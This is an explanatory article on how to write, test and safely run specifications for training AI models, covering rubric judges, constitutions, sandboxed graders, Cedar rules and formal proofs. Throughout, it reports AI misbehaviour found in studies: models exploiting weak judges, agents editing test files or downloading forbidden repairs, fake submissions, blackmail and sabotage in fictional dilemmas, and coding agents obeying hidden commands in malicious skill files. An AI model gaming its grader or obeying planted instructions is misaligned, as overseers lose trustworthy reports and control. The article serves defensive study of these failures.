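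One example suggests why. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, the judge without a checklist scored both a correct translation and a string of fragments in several languages 100. With the checklist, it gave the correct translation 95 and the fragments 0.

Checklists were also worse than the reward models at predicting recorded preferences, especially about safety, where they agreed with 71% of the labels and Skywork agreed with 93%. Feedback can evidently be better for training even if it predicts individual labels less well. Grading all the replies took 92 hours on eight H100 processors. Using five scores per item instead of 25 cut this to 40 hours but made the results less consistent on difficult constraints.

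Later work generates rubrics on a larger scale or changes them during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses RubricHub, a 2026 collection of rubrics that a model wrote from reference replies, and cites methods that add criteria as the policy's behaviour changes.

### Someone has to interpret the words

Every method so far depends on how a model reads a sentence. Lawyers have long studied this problem. In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but the words alone don't settle whether it covers a bicycle or a toy car. The shop's rule also has unclear cases, such as whether a customer who writes "ok, whatever" has explicitly confirmed a refund.

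Courts settle such cases with precedents, appeals and conventions for reading statutes. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI training has no comparable safeguards. The researchers had a panel of models apply written rules to 5,000 scenarios taken from real conversations, then tried two remedies borrowed from law. They rewrote rules on which the models disagreed, as a legislature might amend a statute, and they told the models how to interpret the rules, as legal conventions tell judges. Both remedies made the verdicts more consistent. As with the high agreement in CAPE when annotators merely ran a program, consistency doesn't make a verdict right, and a panel of similar models may share a misreading.

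Readers can differ widely. In the rubric study, five candidate judges applied the same medical criteria to the same replies. Their agreement with the majority of a three-model panel ranged from 62% to 93%.

An overseer could try to leave less to interpretation by writing more specific rules. *Rules versus Standards* (1992), by the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, argues that specific rules take more work to write than general standards but less to apply, because the writer thinks through the cases in advance instead of leaving each one to whoever applies the rule. Specific rules are therefore worth the extra work when similar cases come up often. A judge model makes general standards more practical by reducing the work of applying them, but a misreading that recurs through thousands of training examples does a lot of harm.

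In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023), Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on a single general principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The largest models became harmless assistants and stopped expressing a desire for power, although the principle doesn't mention power. More detailed constitutions still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm.

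Anthropic has since moved towards general principles. *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (Axios, 2026) describes the earlier constitution as a set of explicit principles and guardrails. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was moving away from a simple list. According to the podcast episode *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026), the new document is about 20,000 words long, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised and reinforcement learning. The episode also compares the document with constitutional law.

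*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) keeps a few absolute prohibitions and otherwise prefers judgement to strict rules. It concedes that rules are more predictable and harder to talk a model out of, but warns that a rule applied where it doesn't help may teach the wrong lesson. For instance, a model that must always recommend professional help might learn that protecting itself matters more than the person it is talking to. Where a passage is unclear, the model is asked to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, given its text, its stated reasons and its authors' intentions, though the model must still work out what those intentions were.

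### What a weak judge did to training

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, from researchers at Scale AI, measured how misreadings affect a model in training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, each with its own rubric. They did two training runs in each domain, one with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and one with the stronger, more expensive GPT-OSS-120B, and kept everything else the same.

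A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the judges' work but had no part in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit. They then calculated the exploitation rate:

$$\frac{\text{weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject}}{\text{weight of all newly credited criteria}}$$

Suppose the judge newly credits criteria with a total weight of 20, and all three panel models reject criteria worth 8 of that. The rate is then 40%. A criterion doesn't count as rejected if even one panel model accepts it, so the measure is conservative.

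| Judge and domain | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

A judge's error rate on ordinary outputs can greatly understate its error rate on the outputs that training will produce, so agreement of 83% is less reassuring than it sounds. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited only about 10% of the medical criteria on replies from the untrained model. But training reinforces whatever earns credit, including credit given by mistake. By the end, nearly two-thirds of the new medical credit, by weight, was credit that the whole panel rejected.

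The weak judge's own scores kept rising even after the model trained with it began to get worse on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked there at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the last checkpoint, where it scored 0.316. Larger policies didn't help, because models with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge in medicine to about the same extent.

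The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause:

- In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted a reply that met only some of them.
- In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the reply only implied or left out.
- In 29%, the judge accepted a related idea or the right general topic in place of the specific claim.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. An overseer can probably reduce the errors by splitting compound items and stating exactly what the reply must contain, though the study didn't test this. In the shop's rubric, "obtains an explicit yes before any refund" combines two requirements, the yes and its timing, so a judge could credit a yes that came after the refund.

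Running the panel of three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers also tried a measure that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write replies with the rubric in its context, then measured how much the probability it assigned to those replies fell when the rubric was removed. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric without seeing it. Within each run, the measure correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the score's peak. An overseer could use it to decide when to stop training, but not to identify which criteria the judge had misread.

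### What the rubric left out

A perfect judge can still reward bad replies if the rubric omits something important. The panel compared replies from before and after training, first with the rubric and then without it, to separate such gaps from the judge's errors. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% without it.

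The panel also rated the replies from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised the rating for completeness by 1.07 points but lowered the ratings for factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. After training, the replies were longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was for things a reply should contain, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Only 9% was for being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good medical answer mentions is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of "contain this" criteria that replies met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of other criteria they met fell from 52% to 50%.

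A stronger judge reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it. In medicine, overall quality fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. HealthBench hadn't shown the decline under the strong judge, probably because about three-quarters of its weight is also for things a reply should contain. An overseer who tests a rubric with another of the same kind may miss the same problems the first rubric missed.

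The study has some weaknesses. The researchers trained each configuration only once, and the panel consists of models, which may make the same mistakes as the judges. Lopsided rubrics correlated with worse replies, but nobody retrained with more penalties in the rubric to test whether the imbalance was the cause. However, judge models tend to favour long replies, so that bias is unlikely to explain the panel's preference for the shorter replies from before training.

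Viswanathan and colleagues had met a milder version of the problem when some of their early models wrote an overview of a reply instead of the reply itself. To fix this, they added what is in effect a general principle to every checklist of specific items. The added item, which has the full weight of 100, is whether the reply addresses the request directly, without needless material and in a suitable tone.

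### Training on the reasons

A judge applies a constitution one output at a time, but a model can also learn from documents that explain it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, report what this did to older Claude models at Anthropic. Their main tests put a model in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option 22% of the time on average. The researchers then trained it further on different kinds of example:

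| Further training | Size (tokens) | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| The model behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| The model advises users on their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour alone had little effect, even though they closely resembled the test, but adding the reasons for the behaviour had a large effect. In the advice set, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. This set did as well as the largest set of dilemmas similar to the test, with one twenty-eighth of the text.

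The constitution influenced the advice set mainly in the last step, when Claude compared each draft reply with the relevant passage and rewrote the reply. Without this step, harmful choices rose to 19%. The step is essentially the critique and revision method from 2022, with a longer text and a better model.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on both reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment, although the stories were not about blackmail. Documents taught the constitution's content better than questions and answers with the same information. The benefit survived later reinforcement learning, but that training targeted harmlessness. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that the documents would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

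They also give contrary evidence. Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the test score without improving results on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from those in its training. Even after training on the constitution, models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

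Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also works at Anthropic and was writing after Claude models had attacked real computer systems. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki likewise calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment, in an essay quoted in *Alignment and distrust* (Reece, 2026).

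The two Anthropic accounts are compatible. *Teaching Claude Why* shows that explaining reasons can generalize further than demonstrating behaviour, though only on a limited set of tests and with models that are now old. It doesn't show that a newer model will follow the constitution in a situation nobody tested. The practical lesson for an overseer is to include reasons with the rules and to judge the result on cases that look nothing like the training examples.

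### Recovering principles from ratings

An overseer who already has ratings can ask a model which principles would explain them. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 as inverse constitutional AI. A model proposes principles, the method merges similar ones, and a judge tests whether each principle reproduces the recorded choices. *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries* (2023) similarly describes how to learn formal rules from preferences and labelled examples.

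Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026), in *Towards Spec Learning*, turn the recovered principles into instructions. From 20 preference pairs, their system writes a prompt of 150 to 300 words, which the model then reads before every request. They compared this with DPO on 1,000 pairs, using seven sets of preferences and the same base model. A judge model, GLM-5.1, picked the better of two replies, and the table gives the share of comparisons that the first-named method won:

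| Preferences | Prompt against untuned model | DPO against untuned model | Prompt against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical questions and answers | 66% | 71% | 83% |
| Code with planted bugs | 71% | 67% | 82% |
| General helpfulness | 55% | 70% | 58% |
| Average of all seven sets | 70% | 71% | 75% |

Krishnan and colleagues emphasise the last column, where the prompt beat DPO on every set with one-fiftieth of the data. But the two methods did equally well against the untuned model, which is hard to reconcile with the prompt's 75% win rate against DPO. On the technical questions, the prompt beat the untuned model 66% of the time and DPO beat it 71% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those results would imply that the prompt beats DPO about 44% of the time, but the judge preferred the prompt in 83% of direct comparisons.

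No people rated the replies, and the model that judged them is the likely weak point. It picked the reply with the better recorded label in only 60% to 70% of calibration pairs. On 13% to 25% of requests, its three verdicts formed a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The choice of judge also changed the outcome. With the same settings for writing the prompt, the prompt scored 58% against DPO on general helpfulness with GLM-5.1 as the judge, but 29% with Gemma.

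A better test of the principles is whether they predict choices the system hasn't seen. A judge that counted how many principles each reply met predicted 81% of the recorded choices on average across five sets, compared with 77% for the same judge without the principles. Most of that gain came from one set, secure and insecure code, where accuracy rose from 45% to 67%. The principles made the judge slightly less accurate on two other sets. Principles drawn from twenty pairs can apparently give the judge a rule it lacked, but often they only describe how it would have chosen anyway.

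This approach fails most clearly on general helpfulness, where the preferences cover every kind of request. Prompts produced from 10 to 50 pairs never reliably beat DPO. A few sentences can't summarise that many different reasons, but a trained model can learn patterns that nobody has put into words.

Recovered principles also help an overseer find biases in the ratings. If one of them is "prefer the longer reply", the overseer can delete it without relabelling anything. Krishnan and colleagues warn that if nobody notices such a bias, a model following the prompt will apply it to every reply.

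### Choosing between a principle, a rubric item and code

Code is suitable for requirements that a program can check directly, such as the kettle's delivery status, provided careful readers would always agree on the verdict. Requirements about prose often seem to meet these conditions but don't. In the Spanish example, the program checked whether the text was in Spanish and passed the multilingual fragments, which the judge had scored 0.

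The checklist experiments suggest using both programs and a judge where either could be wrong. On FollowBench, the trained model met every constraint in 75.3% of replies when both scored the checklist items, compared with 73.8% with the judge alone and 73.6% with programs alone where they applied. The gain isn't dependable, since the judge alone did better on formatting constraints, 68.7% to 64.0%. A model wrote the programs and nobody tested them, so the overseer should expect less from generated code than from a rule that someone has checked.

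A rubric item is the better form when the evidence is in the text and a reader has to recognise it. Each item should make one claim and name what counts as evidence. For the shop, "obtains an explicit yes before any refund" becomes two items:

- The agent stated the amount and the account before paying.
- The customer agreed in a later message, also before the payment.

The overseer should then look for bad behaviour that the list doesn't penalise. An agent could meet both items and still add three paragraphs of invented delivery information, so the rubric also needs items for false statements and padding, with enough weight to matter. The check for forbidden payments should still be written in code, which can set the whole score to zero however courteous the reply is.

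Principles are for requirements whose cases nobody can list, such as being kind to a customer who has just lost a parent and wants to return a gift. Applying a principle takes a strong judge, and the overseer should write down the reason for it and a few borderline cases with their decisions. If judges keep disagreeing about a recurring case, the overseer can decide it and add the answer as a rubric item.

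## Running specifications that may be unsafe

An executable specification is code, so running it can do whatever the computer allows, which may include deleting files or leaking passwords. A rating is only data, and storing it can't do either, though a bad rating can teach a model the wrong lesson. The harm from a specification may come from whoever wrote it or from the output it examines. Prose rules carry a similar risk when an agent with tools follows them as instructions.

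### Code from a hostile or careless author

Overseers often run reward code they didn't write. It may come from a language model, a public repository or, on a platform that trains models for customers, a stranger. A hostile author could use the code to steal credentials from the training machine, and even a careless author could do damage with a loop that never ends or a clean-up step that deletes the wrong folder.

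One defence is to scan the code before running it. *CUA-Gym* (2026), which generates training tasks for computer-using agents, rejects reward code that starts other programs or returns success without inspecting anything. It also rejects code whose comments describe a check that the code never performs.

Scanning helps with careless code but is weak protection against a hostile author. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* describes how the company's security testers got past the filter in a library that turns questions about data into Python code. The maintainers fixed the problem, and four months later the testers showed them other ways to get past the filter. NVIDIA concludes that filters are worth having but that only isolation gives a reliable boundary.

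### A harmless checker that runs what the model wrote

A test suite has to execute the program it tests, so it can end up running hostile code. The risk is less obvious when the output is a mathematical expression. To decide whether "1/2" equals "0.5", a checker has to compute both values, and a convenient way to do that in Python is to evaluate the answer as code.

In April 2026, vulnerability databases listed a mistake of this kind, CVE-2026-6878, in ByteDance's open-source training library verl. The flaw is in a function that compares mathematical answers, and in principle it is serious. GitLab's *CVE-2026-6878* (2026) describes it as arbitrary code execution, meaning that text sent for grading could run as a program. As of mid-May, GitLab listed no fix.

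The final severity score is nevertheless low. OSV's *GHSA-h57c-v2v3-5v3v* (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, scores the vulnerability 2.9 out of 10 under the newest version of the standard scoring system and 5.6, or medium, under the previous version. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-6878* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, at first rated it medium under the newest version, but INCIBE changed this to low within a week. The notices describe the attack as complex and difficult, and the scores are based on an assumption of limited damage, although a working exploit is public.

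How much the flaw matters to a particular overseer depends on what the grader can reach, so a general score can't determine it. A successful attacker gains little in a sandbox without credentials, but could gain a great deal on a server that also holds the reference answers. In August 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-55585* (2026) reported that QWED, a tool for verifying language model outputs, had a flaw similar to verl's.

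### Written rules that an agent obeys

An agent with tools can act on what it reads, so even a specification that is only text, such as a constitution or rubric, may be unsafe. Coding agents already load "skill files", documents of instructions that people share through public registries, sometimes with scripts attached. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) tested two agents on 2,826 malicious skill files. Gemini CLI complied with the hidden command in about 96% of runs and Qwen Code in 72% to 74%. The agents explicitly recognised the danger in only 2% of runs.

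Screening skill files before running them catches most attacks but also flags some harmless files. Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScreen*, trained a small model to score skill files and tested it on *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a collection of 9,740 labelled examples. On types of attack absent from training, it caught 95.6% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the harmless ones. A conventional scanner that looks for risky patterns caught 10.5% of the malicious files.

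Suppose a registry holds 10,000 files, 100 of them malicious. At those rates, the model would catch about 96 of the malicious files and flag about 330 harmless ones, which is a manageable number to review. Catching 99 would mean lowering the threshold until the model flagged 22.6% of the harmless files, or about 2,240. If the files came from unfamiliar sources, catching 99 would mean flagging half of them, or about 5,000.

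In one of the unfamiliar sources, for example, the harmless and malicious files came from the same template and differed only in their commands. The trained model flagged all 90 harmless files and all 90 malicious ones, while GPT-5.5 read the commands and flagged none of the harmless files. But across all the unfamiliar sources, GPT-5.5 caught only 43% of the malicious files, so using it to filter the trained model's alarms would let many attacks through.

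In *SkillGate*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) report a filter that caught 77% of malicious files with a false-alarm rate of 1.1%, but they didn't test it against attackers who had studied it. Screening can therefore help decide which files a person should read, but a file that passes still shouldn't get unlimited access. An overseer who borrows a rubric or constitution can also run the judge model without tools, so that a hostile sentence in the text can distort the scores but can't make the model read or change files.

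### Limits to set before the first run

The overseer should first list what the specification needs to read, write and contact, then block everything else. The shop's five-line checker reads a log of refunds and returns one value, so it needs no network and no permission to change files. *CUA-Gym* applies the same idea by having one program write reward code in its own directory, where the program it is paired with can't read that code.

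Network access needs particular care when an agent has a legitimate use for it. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains groups of up to nine agents in 147 environments. In one environment where agents repair software, the researchers removed later versions of the code from the sandbox so that agents couldn't look up the repair. The next audit found that agents in 24 of 66 sessions had downloaded the code or the repair from GitHub instead. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, and the others 0.05.

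Some tasks have to install packages, so the researchers couldn't always turn the network off. They therefore route requests through a proxy outside the sandbox, which allows or refuses each one based on the site, path and request type. Even an approved package registry may carry a later version of the task's own project that contains the repair, so the rules also block that project there.

Time and memory limits stop code that would otherwise exhaust the machine. According to *Graders*, OpenAI allows customers' Python code two minutes, 2 GB of memory, 1 GB of disk space, two processor cores and no network access. OpenAI is retiring the service that runs this code, but Microsoft sets the same limits, except that it allows only one core. *The Missing Half* (2026) points out that without such limits, sandboxed code can still disrupt training through slow operations, large memory requests or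 many large files. It also found several open-source projects that train models on code without any sandbox.

The overseer also has to decide what score to give when a run hits a limit or crashes. OpenAI's service gives 0 if the grading code fails, which is simple but can give a good answer a 0 because of a fault in the grader. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for training coding agents, excludes runs from training when the infrastructure fails. That is fairer, but an agent that could cause such a failure could use it to avoid a bad grade. Failures that the agent can trigger should therefore count against it.

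Grading code should use fixed versions of its dependencies. An update to a mathematics library could change which answers count as equal halfway through training, and a compromised update could introduce malicious code. OpenAI's service lists an exact version for each available package. Du and colleagues store everything the tests need in advance, so that grading never depends on a download. They accepted an increase in median checking time from 2.7 to 3.8 seconds because storing the files makes rewards reproducible.

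Logs belong outside the sandbox, where the code under test can't edit them. Zarov and colleagues record every tool call there. If an agent replaced a system tool with a version that hid its own changes, the log would still show the agent writing to a system directory.

### Where to run the grader

An agent that shares an environment with its grader can change the grade without doing the task. Before adding defences, Du and colleagues found agents editing test files at rates between 2.4% and 19.4%. The simplest precaution is to add the tests only after the agent has finished. In *Train What You Deploy* (2026), the system adds the checker to the sandbox after the agent exits, runs it and deletes it. The agent never sees the checker, but its changes to the sandbox remain when the checker runs.

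*One to More, More to One* (2026) goes further for agents that repair software. Its system applies only the agent's source code changes to a fresh sandbox, then adds the hidden tests. Altered tools and leftover processes stay in the old sandbox. According to *BenchShield* (2026), running the grader in a separate environment closes most of the exposed routes to reward hacking in four of the seven categories it examined.

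The threat model that Zarov and colleagues published for Avalon-M1 explains why no location solves everything. Their agents have administrator rights inside the sandbox and can rewrite almost any file there, including the compiler and the program that runs the platform's commands. The researchers therefore trust nothing inside it. They weighed several ways of grading work that comes out of such a place:

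| Where the grader runs | What it protects | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| In the agent's sandbox | Reference answers, if they stay outside | The agent may have altered the tools that the grader uses |
| In a fresh sandbox | The grader's tools, and other sessions | The work itself may contain stored answers or a forbidden program |
| On the server that holds the reference answers | The grader, from any changes inside the sandbox | The agent's code runs next to the answers, with network access, on a machine that all sessions share |

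They rejected the server because the agent's code could do the most damage there. They also decided that isolation alone wasn't enough, because many of their tasks require the agent to write a large program from scratch in a particular language. A fresh sandbox limits what such a program can do while it runs, but doesn't show whether the agent wrote all of it or packed someone else's program inside.

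One solution is to grade inside the sandbox but check the sandbox's condition from outside. Reference answers stay on the server, and hidden tests enter the sandbox only when the agent submits its work. The server compares the sandbox's tools and test inputs with a record made before the agent started, and repeats the comparison after grading before it gives any credit. Separate checks on the source code and the build establish that the agent wrote the program in the required language.

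The researchers acknowledge that the comparison relies on tools inside the sandbox, so an agent that replaced several of them in a coordinated way might falsify its outcome. They haven't seen this happen, and the outside log should reveal it. For a small repair, where the result is a few changed lines of source code, the fresh sandbox looks like the better choice because it avoids the problem.

Whichever location the overseer chooses, somebody has to confirm that the isolation is working. In one Avalon-M1 task, agents had to write a database server in Rust, and one submission merely started a server written in Python. A restricted environment should have prevented this, but it had never switched on, and the grader had run every submission with full access without any warning. When the restriction fails, Zarov and colleagues still grade the submission, record the failure with the result, and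 rely on the checks of the source code. They decided against refusing to grade because an agent could then break the restriction on purpose to avoid a grade.

Isolation can also fail because a sandbox is software with bugs. *The Off-Support Barrier* (2026) notes this about the sandbox escape in the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face. These bugs are a reason to keep credentials and reference answers out of a sandbox even when it seems secure.

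### What a restricted language makes checkable

When specifications can be arbitrary code, no tool can always tell whether one is safe before it runs. Suppose a tool could tell, for any program, whether it will ever delete a file. Someone could then take any program P and write a new one that simulates P without deleting any real files, and deletes one if the simulation ends. Checking the new program with the tool would show whether P ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P, so the tool can't exist.

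Rice's theorem, from 1951, extends the result to every property of what programs do, except properties that all programs have or that none have. The theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, a reader can see that the five-line checker finishes and deletes nothing. A tool can also reject every program it can't verify as safe, but it will then reject some safe ones.

A restricted language takes another approach, by leaving out the features that make programs hard to analyse. Cedar, which Amazon Web Services developed, is a language for rules about who may do what. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, explain that a rule can permit or forbid a request but can't change anything, and that the language has no general loops, so every decision finishes. Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids always overrides one that permits.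 The shop's two conditions fit in one rule:

```
permit(principal, action == Action::"Refund", resource)
when {
  resource.status == "delivered" &&
  resource.allowedAccounts.contains(context.paidTo)
};
```

Because the language is so limited, a program can translate rules into logical formulas and answer questions about every possible request. For example, an engineer might accidentally drop the condition on delivery while tidying up the shop's rules. Cedar's analysis would show that the new rules aren't equivalent to the old ones and produce a request that they treat differently, such as a refund for a kettle in transit. The analysis finds a difference whenever one exists, even in cases that nobody thought to test. In the tests by Cutler and colleagues, answering such questions took 75 milliseconds on average.

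These guarantees cover the rules as written, and they assume that Cedar itself works correctly. Cutler and colleagues proved properties of a mathematical model of the language, then compared the model with the real software on random inputs. By 2024, these tests had found nearly two dozen bugs.

In exchange for this certainty, Cedar can't express much of what an overseer wants. It has no memory, so it can't specify that a confirmation must come before a refund. Another program has to record the confirmation and pass it in as a fact. Like the five-line checker, Cedar can't require a refund. It also returns only yes or no, so it is unsuitable for a reward that measures degrees.

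Simple rules can still cover a large part of the safety and security requirements for many agents. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined these requirements in three benchmarks, including τ-bench's successor. They found that software could enforce 74% of the requirements without a model's judgement, and that 95% of those needed only simple checks, such as validating a request before carrying it out. Enforcement didn't reduce how often agents completed their tasks and sometimes increased it, possibly because an agent whose action was blocked could try a permitted one instead. But these agents had narrow jobs and fixed sets of tools, and someone had already written down their requirements. Of the 80 safety and security benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 85% stated no requirements precise enough to verify.

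A language model can help write the rules. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, had one model translate 88 written rules for a medical-records agent into Cedar. Cedar's tools checked the translation for errors and contradictions, and a judge model checked whether it kept the original meaning. Hong and colleagues had hand-coded only 23 of these rules.

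When Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs on ordinary tasks, their rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs that tried to change a record. They present this as evidence of broader coverage, but they didn't measure whether the agent could still do its job, and a rule set that refused every change would score 100%. The two rules that blocked the most requests require the agent to restate the patient's identity and obtain confirmation before any change. Both depend on the earlier conversation, which Cedar can't track, so some of the refusals may be mistakes. Cedar's analysis can find contradictions in translated rules, but a person still has to check that the translations preserve the original meaning.

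It makes sense for the shop to write its prohibitions on refunds in Cedar, where an engineer can compare each new version with the last. Checks that need memory, and any reward that varies by degree, can stay in ordinary code inside a sandbox.

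## Testing a specification before training on it

A sandbox limits the damage a specification can do, but it doesn't show whether the specification describes what its author wants. The longest record of this problem is in program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from specifications, where researchers keep finding programs that meet every stated requirement but don't do what the author wanted. One branch, automated program repair, searches for code changes that fix bugs. The problem has shaped that branch for more than a decade, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

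### From examples to formal statements

The simplest way to specify a program is to list some inputs and the output each should produce, but many programs fit any short list. A function that returns yes or no for each of 1,000 possible inputs can behave in 2<sup>1000</sup> ways, and 20 correct examples still leave 2<sup>980</sup> of them.

TiCoder, a system that asks a programmer about examples before offering any code, illustrates this on a small scale. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe a function that should return true for two runs of lowercase letters joined by one underscore. A language model wrote three candidates, and all three accept "aa_bb". But one of them also accepts a capital letter at the start, and another accepts a string with several underscores. TiCoder scores each possible example by how evenly it splits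 the candidates:

$$s = \frac{\min(\text{number that pass},\ \text{number that fail})}{\max(\text{number that pass},\ \text{number that fail})}$$

The example "aa_bb" scores 0 because every candidate passes. An example with two underscores splits the candidates two against one, so it scores 0.5. If the programmer answers that the function should return false for it, that answer rules out both wrong candidates. An overseer who can check only a few examples should choose them the same way.

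A test suite is a larger set of examples with a harness, the program that runs them and reports the results. Either part can be wrong. Wu and colleagues describe an early repair experiment on PHP that used the patched interpreter to help judge its own tests. They also cite a study of two repair systems in which wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. The systems found fewer correct repairs when they searched more widely, because they stopped at an early patch that passed. Reinforcement learning also searches for whatever passes, so a weak test suite is likely to cause similar trouble.

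New tests can be easy to generate if a correct program already exists. *Synthesizing Executable Specifications to Improve AI Programming Agents*, a Berkeley dissertation, pairs a reference solution with a program that generates inputs, which together can produce any number of tests. Each test treats the reference solution's output as correct, even in cases that the solution's author never considered.

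Preconditions and postconditions apply to every input rather than to a fixed list of inputs. A precondition states what must be true before a function runs, and a postcondition states what must be true of its result. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list. For [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], this could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4], or dropping every number that repeats, which gives [1, 3, 4]. Lahiri's postcondition for the second meaning requires that each number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and that each number that occurs exactly once in the input is in the result. This postcondition settles the ambiguity, but it would also accept [4, 3, 1, 1], because it doesn't restrict the order of the result or repeats within it.

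Some requirements can't be expressed as preconditions and postconditions. *SWE-Proof* (2026) built such conditions and machine-checked proofs for real fixes to Python projects. On one benchmark, this worked for 242 of 266 tasks with every verification tool tested. In 22 of the other 24 tasks, the fix changed nothing that such conditions can check.

### What a proof establishes

A full formal statement describes everything a program must do, and a proof that the program meets it covers all possible inputs. The proof is only as useful as the statement. Lahiri gives an example in Dafny, a language whose tools check such proofs. The task was to find the elements common to two lists. The statement required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had rated the statement "strong".

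A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this statement. An empty result has no elements that could break either rule, so a proof that the program is correct would be valid but worthless. The statement also needed to require that every element found in both lists be in the result. An automatic test found the fault by altering correct outputs and checking whether the statement rejected the altered versions. Across the whole collection, such tests found three specifications that the experts had mislabelled and two with inconsistencies from copying and pasting.

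Proofs now take much less human work to write. Verifying a single operating system kernel, seL4, once took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that it had worked with a partner called Theorem to have Claude write machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first patched bugs it had found.

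One of the 123 is a library for RISC-V chips. Its proof shows that test programs built from the library, running in a single thread, can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Ordinary testing couldn't establish that. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs, multiple threads, or whether the library computes the right results. Properties like the absence of memory errors suit this approach because they mean much the same for every library, so people are less likely to specify the wrong one. An overseer who wants to know whether a refund agent treats customers properly has no such standard property to check.

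### How often tests accept wrong programs

Published estimates of how often code that passes its tests is still wrong range from under 2% to about half, partly because researchers count different things. At the low end, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 code repairs that passed the benchmark's tests for contest problems but differed from the reference solution. The official judge of the contest site LeetCode rejected 4 of them. *Are “Solved Issues” in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that an average of 7.8% of passing patches failed tests that the project's developers had written but the benchmark didn't run.

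The high-end figure comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four experienced open-source developers reviewed 296 contributions from AI agents and, according to The Decoder, would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests. Many of the rejected patches didn't fix the underlying problem, but developers also reject working code for other reasons, so half is too high an estimate of how many were wrong.

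These figures are shares of accepted patches, so they depend on how good the agent is. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct patch and 20% of wrong ones. If an agent gets 90% of its patches right, only about 2% of the accepted patches are wrong, compared with 64% if it gets 10% right. A checker that looks reliable on a strong agent's work may therefore do badly early in training, when most attempts are wrong.

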